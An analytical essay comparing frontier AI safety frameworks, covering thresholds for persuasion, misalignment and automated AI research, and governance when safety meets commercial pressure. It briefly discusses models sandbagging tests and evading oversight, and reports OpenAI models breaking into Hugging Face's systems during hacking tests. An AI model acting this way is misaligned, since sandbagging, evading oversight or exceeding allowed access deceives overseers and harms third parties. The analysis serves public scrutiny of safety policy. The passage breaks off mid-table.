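OpenAI added nuclear weapons to the list in April 2025 for a different reason. It said that much of the necessary expertise is classified, that builders need fissile material and specialized equipment, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. Google DeepMind does have a threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons, the same one it uses for chemical and biological weapons, but having a threshold doesn't give the company access to classified research.

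### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, included thresholds for persuasion. A model would reach the Critical threshold, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, if it could create content persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on certain beliefs. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 because the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. It added that many of them needed society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws for tracing where online content comes from. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would enforce its usage rules by monitoring how people use its models after release.

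thezvi was not convinced. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but said that this did not get OpenAI "off the hook". He also reported that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, had recommended bringing persuasion back, at least as a research category.

The old threshold makes OpenAI's argument about severity hard to accept in full. A chatbot that moves a few voters probably won't cause thousands of deaths, but a model that could persuade almost anyone to act might, because its user could direct it at a military officer or the operator of a chemical plant. OpenAI's argument justifies a high threshold for persuasion better than it justifies having none. OpenAI says it continues to study its models' persuasive abilities, but if it had made persuasion a research category, it would also have committed to developing threat models and rigorous tests.

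Thirteen months later, manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework covers influence operations and election interference under the heading of harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing beforehand. This is plausible for influence campaigns, which people run through many accounts over weeks or months. But monitoring finds manipulation only after the model is in use, so it can't help OpenAI decide whether to release the model.

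Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. A representative told Axios that the company had developed a new set of evaluations for it, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In the current version, a model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in certain high-stakes contexts, so that additional severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind says the threshold is exploratory and may change substantially.

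That label gives Google DeepMind wide discretion, and much depends on how large a change it would call substantial. Both companies consider research on manipulation immature, but they drew different conclusions from that. Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model against its thresholds before the first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It therefore has to form at least a rough view about manipulation each time, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require OpenAI to do so.

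### Google DeepMind's threshold for misalignment

Google DeepMind has found it harder to decide where misalignment belongs in its framework. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research among the domains in the May 2024 version. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes how the February 2025 version added deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developer's goals. In April 2026, Google DeepMind merged misalignment with automated AI research. It also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not yet severe enough for a Critical Capability Level.

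Google DeepMind's tracked level for misalignment concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it can discover details of its own deployment and evade basic oversight so well that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out a significant loss of human control. The company then periodically assesses the remaining misalignment risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

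*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research organization GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels because they prompt earlier action. But it calls this definition notably vague and says it is unclear which evaluations would decide whether a model has reached the level. The author considers this arguably the most important tracked level to get right. The tracked and critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have a similar problem, since they differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe". According to the author, Google DeepMind does not explain what this distinction means in practice.

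Google DeepMind's framework has another gap above the tracked level. It requires a safety case only when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, and in this domain those levels depend on how far a model accelerates or automates AI research. No critical level covers the ability to deceive and evade oversight, so a model could become far better at both and remain at the tracked level if it did not speed up research very much. Google DeepMind may reasonably expect these abilities to grow along with research ability, and a model that does much of a company's research also has more opportunities for sabotage. But if deception and evasion improve faster than research ability, the framework would require a safety case too late.

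### Tests that do not decide the result

Developers run tests even where they have set no pass mark. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model its framework covers. For each evaluation, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached a capability threshold. If a model stays below these scores, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has reached neither the High nor the Critical threshold. The group can also ask for a closer investigation, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, if it needs more evidence. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

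In its governance framework, OpenAI adds that some evaluations can help rule out a capability, but that a model which passes them does not necessarily have it. A low score can therefore be stronger evidence than a high one. This makes sense when the test is easier than the real task, because a model that fails a virology exam is unlikely to be much help in building a virus. But a low score is less reliable if the model can sandbag, or deliberately underperform. OpenAI partly allows for this by treating any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what the model can do, but a lower bound is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability.

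The written thresholds are also open to interpretation. AI Lab Watch found OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity vague, and worried that models might massively boost human attackers before they automated anything. The threshold could be read to cover this, since it includes any removal of existing bottlenecks to scaling cyberattacks, "including by" automation. But it does not specify what testers should look for besides automation.

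Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold differently, by whether a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. To apply this definition, the company has to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do. Two people who agreed about the model's skills could disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold if one expected more attackers.

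Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment, but it does not publish their values. The company may change a threshold after a model sets off an alert if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. Suppose the alert is set at 10 out of 20 hacking exercises, a model solves 12, and experts decide that the exercises are too easy. Raising the alert to 15 could be the right decision, but without the published values, people outside the company would not know about the change and could not ask the experts to justify it.

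Meta also ultimately relied on judgment to apply its thresholds. In its July evaluation of the model Muse Spark 1.1, Meta (2026) wrote that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, met the "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological risks and for cybersecurity. It rated the model "moderate or lower" for loss of control, a domain newly added to its framework. It concluded that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk in every domain to "moderate or lower", and released the model. Because Meta used the same scale before and after safeguards, readers can see from the ratings what the safeguards are supposed to have achieved, but not how close the decision was.

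In August 2026 OpenAI likewise announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Developers can partly make up for weak tests by treating their own uncertainty as a reason to act. This depends on how readily they admit uncertainty, and a developer in a hurry may be too quick to feel certain.

### Whether a pass mark fixes the risk

xAI's limits on restricted answers and on lying avoid most of these ambiguities, but neither number measures a dangerous capability. The first depends on how often the model refuses. A model that knew exactly how to make a nerve agent would pass if it reliably declined to explain, while one that knew nothing useful could fail by answering too freely. In the common form of a framework, this number belongs with the safeguards and doesn't show whether a model needs them.

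Models with the same score can also pose very different risks. Suppose that two successive models each answer 4% of the restricted questions, which is under xAI's limit of 5%. The first repeats what is in textbooks, while the second gives a complete procedure and corrects the user's mistakes, so an answer from the second would help an attacker far more. If the second model also has ten times as many users, who ask restricted questions at the same rate, it will give ten times as many answers. To hold the risk steady, xAI would have to lower the limit as its models became more capable and more popular.

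A broader measure of capability would avoid the confusion with refusals. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that shared safety standards should limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed a set limit. OpenAI favors basing these limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations.

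Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a text in small pieces and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* pieces that actually came next, then:

> perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

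The formula is exact, but it would not give regulators a reliable common limit. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that values are hard to compare between laboratories. One difficulty is that models can divide text differently. If a model treats a word as one piece and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. Another model might split the word into two pieces and give each a probability of 1/4. It predicts the whole word equally well (1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16), but its perplexity is 4. Laboratories could correct for this by counting characters instead of pieces, but they would still have to agree on which text to use.

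Pachocki also acknowledged that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is the more serious problem for safety, because a developer could make a model much better at planning a cyberattack without changing its perplexity. Outsiders would also struggle to enforce such a limit at present because, according to InfoCom, OpenAI's published values come from the company's internal code and third parties cannot verify them.

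Pass marks would be more useful if a high score counted as showing that a model had reached a capability level, but a low score was not enough to rule it out. OpenAI could publish its indicative thresholds and treat any model that exceeded one as having reached the corresponding level, unless it published convincing evidence to the contrary. Not clearing models on low scores alone would address Anthropic's concern that predefined tests miss emerging risks. The tests may still be too conservative, which is Anthropic's other concern, so developers would sometimes have to delay a harmless model or explain publicly why they were changing the test.

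## Why has the threshold for automated AI research been rewritten so often?

If AI models could do much of the work of building their successors, every other danger a framework covers might arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare safeguards. A threshold for automated AI research is hard to write because it has to describe the pace of a whole company's work as well as the skills of one model. Anthropic has reworded its threshold repeatedly since October 2024, and in November 2026 it announced that it had met the latest version.

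Some of the rewriting was to be expected. When Anthropic explained the February 2026 overhaul of its policy, it described the original as an attempt to deal with risks that did not exist when it was written. It noted that language models in 2023 were essentially chat interfaces.

### From a junior researcher to the whole staff

In October 2024 Anthropic's threshold combined the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research with the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which is growth in computing power together with growth in how efficiently algorithms use it. A model can have the first ability without the second. For example, a model that runs routine experiments as well as a new graduate may hardly speed up a company whose progress depends on its senior researchers. In March 2025, in the update that also dropped the ASL-4 promise, Anthropic put the two abilities in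 separate levels and gave more detail on the safeguards for each.

Anthropic has listed its thresholds in a table since the February 2026 overhaul. By April, the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) covered any field where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. Anthropic tests only for AI research for now, because that field suits its models' strengths and is easier to assess. Faster AI research could also lead to all the other threats.

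The table no longer has a level for entry-level research. Anthropic says there that it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards, and the level it removed fits that description. That level had a weakness, though, because models have uneven skills. A model that outperformed senior staff at some tasks might still fail at something a junior researcher does every day, so it would not have "fully" automated the junior's job.

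### Two ways to cross the threshold

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July text that still applied in November, the company can meet the threshold in either of two ways.

One test is whether a developer's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning no more than five times what it spends on them. If the research staff costs $1 billion a year, models that could do all of their work for $4 billion would meet the test. Doing nine-tenths of the work would not be enough, even at almost no cost.

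A company could therefore speed up its research enormously without meeting this condition. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

The other route covers that case. It requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to produce even greater acceleration.

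Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of ordinary progress in one year. In its example, a developer ordinarily triples its computing power and triples its algorithmic efficiency each year:

> ordinary year: 3 × 3 = 9
>
> year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81

Growth compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly growth factor. A developer with a yearly factor of 18 instead of 9 would have progressed only about 1.3 times as fast.

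Anthropic warns that doubling the overall pace of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, which makes a ninefold gain, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still triples, efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which means AI has to triple the pace of algorithmic progress.

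*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) takes the calculation further. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation of Anthropic. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so discoveries do not speed up as much as thinking does. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress must become two to three times as fast, which requires labor to speed up by roughly four to nine times. Easier discoveries are made first, so she estimates that the labor speedup needed would be perhaps ten times after several months of faster progress. In the same simple model, doubling researchers' speed would raise overall progress by about 20%.

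### What changed by July

In April Anthropic compared its pace only with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. By July it also required double the fastest pace it had sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. The trend also had to seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas in April Anthropic required only that it "could" do so.

Suppose the models of Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier, have gained 10 points a year on a capability index for three model generations, with no help from AI. Then chips become scarce and the easy ideas run out.

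| Situation | Yearly gain without AI | Added by AI | Total | Doubled under April wording? | Doubled under July wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 10 | 0 | 10 | No | No |
| Other sources slow, AI makes up the loss | 5 | 5 | 10 | Yes | No |
| AI's contribution grows further | 5 | 15 | 20 | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, Larkfield is going twice as fast as it would without AI, but no faster than before. The July wording excludes this case.

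The exclusion makes sense if the danger is speed, because Larkfield's safety staff still have as much time between models as before, and nobody outside the company would see AI progress accelerate. The change also lets Larkfield check the threshold against its own past record, instead of relying entirely on a guess about how it would have done without AI.

But Larkfield now relies on AI for half of its progress, and Anthropic plans some safeguards for that situation, including logging all critical AI development and searching the logs for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned systems would cover models able to sabotage such work, but the company's own plan for that threshold is mainly to describe the risk and how it is monitored. Larkfield's pace could also rise suddenly without any improvement in the AI. If chips became plentiful again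 and the other sources recovered to 10, the total would reach 15.

The case in the second row is plausible. In Cotra's model, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to sustain a given pace, because ideas get harder to find. A threshold for the share of research that depends on AI, alongside the one for speed, would cover what the July wording leaves out.

The new baseline can also rise. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic was fairly confident in its August Risk Report that its 2025 speedup came from factors other than AI, but believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. If a speedup like that lasted three generations without "significant" AI help, it would become the baseline against which a doubling is measured. Anthropic does not define "significant", so its interpretation of the word could decide whether the same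 rate of progress counts as a dramatic acceleration or as normal.

### Measuring progress without AI

Anthropic still has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, which it can't observe. The most readily available figures measure how much of the work its models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

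The share of work Claude does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, they would finish about 1.35 times as fast. In Cotra's model, that would add less than 10% to overall progress. Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, so the effect is larger, but the 26% figure doesn't measure by how much. The figure is compatible with Anthropic's finding that progress had not yet doubled. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

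Surveying staff has other problems. METR concluded that Anthropic's survey for the February report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated estimates in such surveys. By the autumn, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

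In Cotra's model, an error in these figures could change whether the threshold is met. Before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, a 12-fold speedup in labor would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast, which is above the threshold. If the true speedup was sixfold, half the staff's estimate, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast, which is below it.

The best public evidence comes from tests of successive models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its staff. They found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The result depended on unreleased models. As thezvi pointed out, someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been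 one jump and no lasting change in pace.

METR attributed the acceleration to AI by ruling out other causes. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, which could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

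Taken literally, these central estimates imply that without AI, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace. Its actual pace was 1.9 times the old pace, or about 1.6 times the pace without AI. That is less than a doubling on both of Anthropic's baselines, but the estimates are uncertain enough that either ratio could exceed two. Cotra read the same report and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

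Anthropic could narrow the range with an experiment that randomly assigns some teams to use only last year's models for several months and compares their results with the other teams'. This would be expensive, and the teams would share code and discoveries, which would make the difference look smaller than it was. The experiment would also measure the speed of teams rather than of the whole company, so someone would still need a model like Cotra's to estimate the effect on the company.

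Rounding also mattered. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it called a speedup above two plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The evidence is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to have any practical meaning, but under the policy that difference can decide whether the threshold is met.

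### What Anthropic activated in November

Anthropic first announced the decision in its prospectus, the document a company files with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public. On 2 November 2026 it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Eight days later it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

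According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported on the eve of the share listing that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was almost certainly the threshold for automated research, under the criterion of doubled progress. Anthropic did not claim that its models could replace its researchers, and it wrote in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November, that this model did not seem close to doing so. It also judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

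The two statements are compatible because Anthropic can meet the threshold based on an expectation. Allowing this makes sense because test scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it is finished, so a company that waited for them would act late. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

Outsiders cannot check this expectation because Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It had also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, along with most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The determination also leaves unclear which model, if any, counts as "highly capable", a label that triggers further commitments. Anthropic applies the label to a model that crosses this threshold, but the company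 has now crossed it because of a trend, while its newest released model has not.

Besides the logging, Anthropic's policy for this threshold includes plans for ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models have dangerous goals, and Risk Reports with outside review. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it completed one of its planned measures on 6 October, when it met its goal of matching or exceeding its bug-bounty participants at finding ways around its weapons filters. The roadmap gives target dates for such work, but Anthropic describes its contents as public goals, not hard commitments.

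Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported complaints that readers could not judge the data behind METR's conclusion and that METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation for access. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had defended the redactions on 5 November in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

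That argument may justify hiding the methods behind the speedup. It is a weaker reason to withhold a forecast alone, such as an expected rate of progress and its range, because competitors would learn little from it about how to achieve that rate.

On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement. Signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling prospective investors that self-improvement was the company's competitive advantage. The prospectus gives his accusation some support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic planned to "close the loop" and claimed it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

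In an essay of 30 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. These steps partly address Tegmark's criticism because they delay Anthropic's work, but they slow a process that Tegmark thinks the company should not be pursuing at all.

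### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the line

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for automated AI research, but Meta's current framework has no separate domain for it. The Google DeepMind entry in the table comes from its September 2025 framework, and version 3.1 still distinguishes between accelerating research and automating it.

| Developer | Acceleration | Automation | Compared with |
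|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | Progress doubles | Models could replace the entire research staff at competitive cost | Expected pace without AI, and fastest sustained pace without it |
| OpenAI, High | Like giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | – | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | A superhuman research agent | Progress in 2024 |
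| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Progress speeds up substantially | A model could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost | Historical rates |

Anthropic's doubling threshold falls between OpenAI's two levels. If Anthropic employees' reports are even roughly right, the company's internal models would probably reach High on OpenAI's scale, but a speedup of 1.9 is far below the fivefold acceleration required for Critical. In Anthropic's example, a year at five times the usual pace would multiply effective scale by 9⁵, or about 59,000, compared with 81 at double the pace.

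OpenAI's choice of a fixed year avoids much of the trouble with Anthropic's baselines. OpenAI can tell how long a generation of models took in 2024 without estimating how fast it would have worked without AI, and a later burst of progress doesn't raise the threshold. OpenAI still has to decide what counts as a generation and whether the model caused the acceleration. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially", so it could reasonably set its threshold below Anthropic's or well above it.

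However, a sustained acceleration takes time to measure. If OpenAI progressed at five times the 2024 rate for four months before concluding that it had reached the Critical threshold, it would already have made as much progress as 20 months at the 2024 rate would bring. OpenAI therefore treats the superhuman research agent as the leading indicator and the fivefold acceleration as the lagging one. Anthropic can act earlier because its policy lets it rely on a forecast, but until it publishes that forecast, outsiders cannot tell whether it acted at the right time.

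## Who decides when safety and commercial goals conflict?

Once a developer concludes that a model has reached a capability threshold, it may have to postpone a launch, disappoint a large customer or leave rented chips underused. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mostly specified who will decide in such cases, rather than setting a rule for resolving the conflict.

Suppose testers at the fictional Larkfield find a weakness in its safeguards a week before a launch worth $500 million. If Larkfield's framework rules out revenue and launch dates as reasons to accept a weaker safeguard, the committee only has to judge how serious the weakness is. If the framework just leaves the decision to the committee, its members may also ask whether fixing the weakness is worth $500 million. In that case, outsiders would know whom to blame afterwards, but they couldn't predict the decision or show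 that it broke a rule.

### Anthropic's chief executive and safety officer

At Anthropic, staff with relevant expertise draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about developing or releasing the models. The chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree.

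The RSO has considerable power on paper. The job includes approving relevant decisions about models, ensuring that safety work has enough resources, and checking that major contracts are consistent with the policy. An RSO could presumably object to a contract that promised a customer a new model by a fixed date regardless of test results. The RSO also interprets the policy and, together with the chief executive, proposes changes to it. The board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

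The chief executive and the RSO make the decision on a Risk Report, and the board and the trust normally learn of it afterwards. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if a major reason for going ahead is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models (marginal risk).

This exception applies only to arguments about rivals, so a commercial motive alone would not trigger it. If Anthropic wanted to release a model early to keep a $5 billion contract, and its chief executive and RSO considered the risk acceptable without comparing it with anyone else's, the policy would not require a vote by the board or the trust. Someone also has to judge whether marginal risk played a "major" role in the decision. Because the RSO interprets the policy, one of the two people whose decision might need approval has a say in whether it does.

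The exception is weaker still for models that Anthropic releases between its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. If such a model is significantly more capable than those already analyzed, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis, but the policy requires approval from the board and the trust only for Risk Reports.

Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it has to approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. If a possible breach concerns the RSO, they can take it to a member of the board. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it does not review the substance of the decisions. These checks make a breach harder to hide, but if the chief executive and the RSO followed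 the procedure and still gave too much weight to revenue, staff would have no breach to report.

### OpenAI's advisers and leadership

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a model is "safe enough to deploy", as OpenAI put it when it introduced the current framework, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

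This arrangement has the advantage that the group can answer the safety question without having to consider the launch date. But its members are leaders from different parts of OpenAI, so they also have an interest in the company's commercial success. If OpenAI published each of the group's recommendations alongside the final decision, readers could count how often leadership had overruled the group, and whether it had chosen more or less caution.

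At least once in 2026, OpenAI planned to involve these bodies only after an incident. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it would discuss its review of the incident with the committee and the advisory group once the review was complete. That is a reasonable way to learn from an accident, but someone had to decide sooner which training to stop and for how long.

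Google DeepMind has been less specific about who decides. Its February 2025 framework left it to the appropriate corporate governance body to judge whether a safety case was adequate.

### Reasons to go ahead

Anthropic should not count its own profit as a benefit in itself when it explains in a Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks, because the policy aims for benefits to exceed costs "from the perspective of the world at large". Benefits would include a model helping hospitals find new drugs, but not a contract that only moves $1 billion from a rival to Anthropic.

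Safety and commercial goals are hard to keep apart in practice. Anthropic could argue that the contract would pay for safety research, or that a company with more customers has more influence on lawmakers. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, its policy explicitly lets it count its ability to contribute to safety research and policy as a benefit of advancing the frontier, and almost any profitable launch increases that ability. Because the policy gives no weights, the chief executive and the RSO could accept such an argument for one model and reject it for the next without contradicting the text.

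Anthropic acknowledges that the work in its Frontier Safety Roadmap sometimes requires sacrifices and "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It relies on publicity to protect this work. It publishes its goals, reports whether it has met them, and says it will strive not to weaken a goal simply because it was unable to reach it. A manager who wants to move engineers from security to a new product therefore risks an embarrassing progress report. That pressure may well be effective when the embarrassment would be worse for the company than delaying the product, but it is likely to be weakest when the most money is at stake.

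As written, OpenAI's standard for release is stricter, because benefits do not offset risks. The company must sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, however profitable the model would be. Commercial interests can still affect the decision, because executives who want to launch may be quicker to judge that the safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk.

For models at the Critical level, the OpenAI framework also comes close to setting a rule for conflicts between safety and commercial goals. The company is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The rule has no exception for revenue, and an outsider who knew that a Critical model was still in training could ask to see the standard. But OpenAI writes the standard itself, so it can resume development whenever it finishes one.

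### The duty to balance

Because Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, its directors have more legal freedom to choose safety over profit than directors of an ordinary company. Those directors can give up short-term profit, but they generally have to justify it by the long-term interests of stockholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic has to balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

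A duty to balance is weaker than a duty to put safety first. For example, Anthropic's directors could justify giving up $2 billion in sales to test a model for another two months by citing the company's purpose, or justify releasing it on time by citing the interests of stockholders and of the patients or businesses who would benefit from it. A court would be unlikely to find either decision unlawful. Delaware also lets only stockholders above a minimum holding sue to enforce the duty, so a person harmed by the model could not use it against the company.

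Because of the law, it matters who chooses the directors. The trust generally elects a majority of Anthropic's board. The company's seven founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The founders include chief executive Dario Amodei, who sits on the board, and president Daniela Amodei, who chairs it.

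*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) argues that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. They do have votes, but the founders can outvote all of them together. Shareholders therefore cannot force Anthropic to release products faster or to delay them over safety concerns.

The trust is the main check on the founders, but according to thezvi, they can overrule it if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Trustees of that kind might notice a conflict of interest or a skipped procedure, but they would depend on others to tell them that a safety argument was poor.

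### What the prospectus tells investors

Anthropic warns investors that safety problems could cost them money. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), the company writes that it may discover some of a model's capabilities only after release, and may then have to withdraw, retrain or modify the model "at significant expense". It also warns that it may fail to achieve its purpose. These warnings cover both investors who lose money because of a delay and those who object to a reckless release. Companies include such warnings largely to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic would do.

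The figures in the prospectus better show the pressure on Anthropic's decision-makers. The New Republic reported that the company has committed to $475 billion of computing agreements over the next decade, most of which it cannot cancel. That averages about $900 million a week, which Anthropic owes whether or not it releases anything new. Two business customers account for roughly a fifth of its revenue, so losing one over a delayed model would hurt. But the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so a delay of a few weeks would not threaten its survival.

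thezvi read the prospectus as playing down how much Anthropic would pay for safety. In his view, it also showed that the company would not slow down on its own and would do so only as part of an industry-wide effort. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced a delay of its own.

### Four decisions in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back training or releases several times in the second half of 2026. The table gives the four clearest cases.

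| Decision | Who decided | Cost | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (announced 18 August) | OpenAI, no person or body named | "Great cost and delays" to research, from the wider security work | Only in part |
| OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models for 11 days (September) | OpenAI, no person or body named | Lost ground to competitors | A review, but no halt of a set length |
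| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | OpenAI, no person or body named | A release planned for October | Possibly, depending on "sufficiently" |
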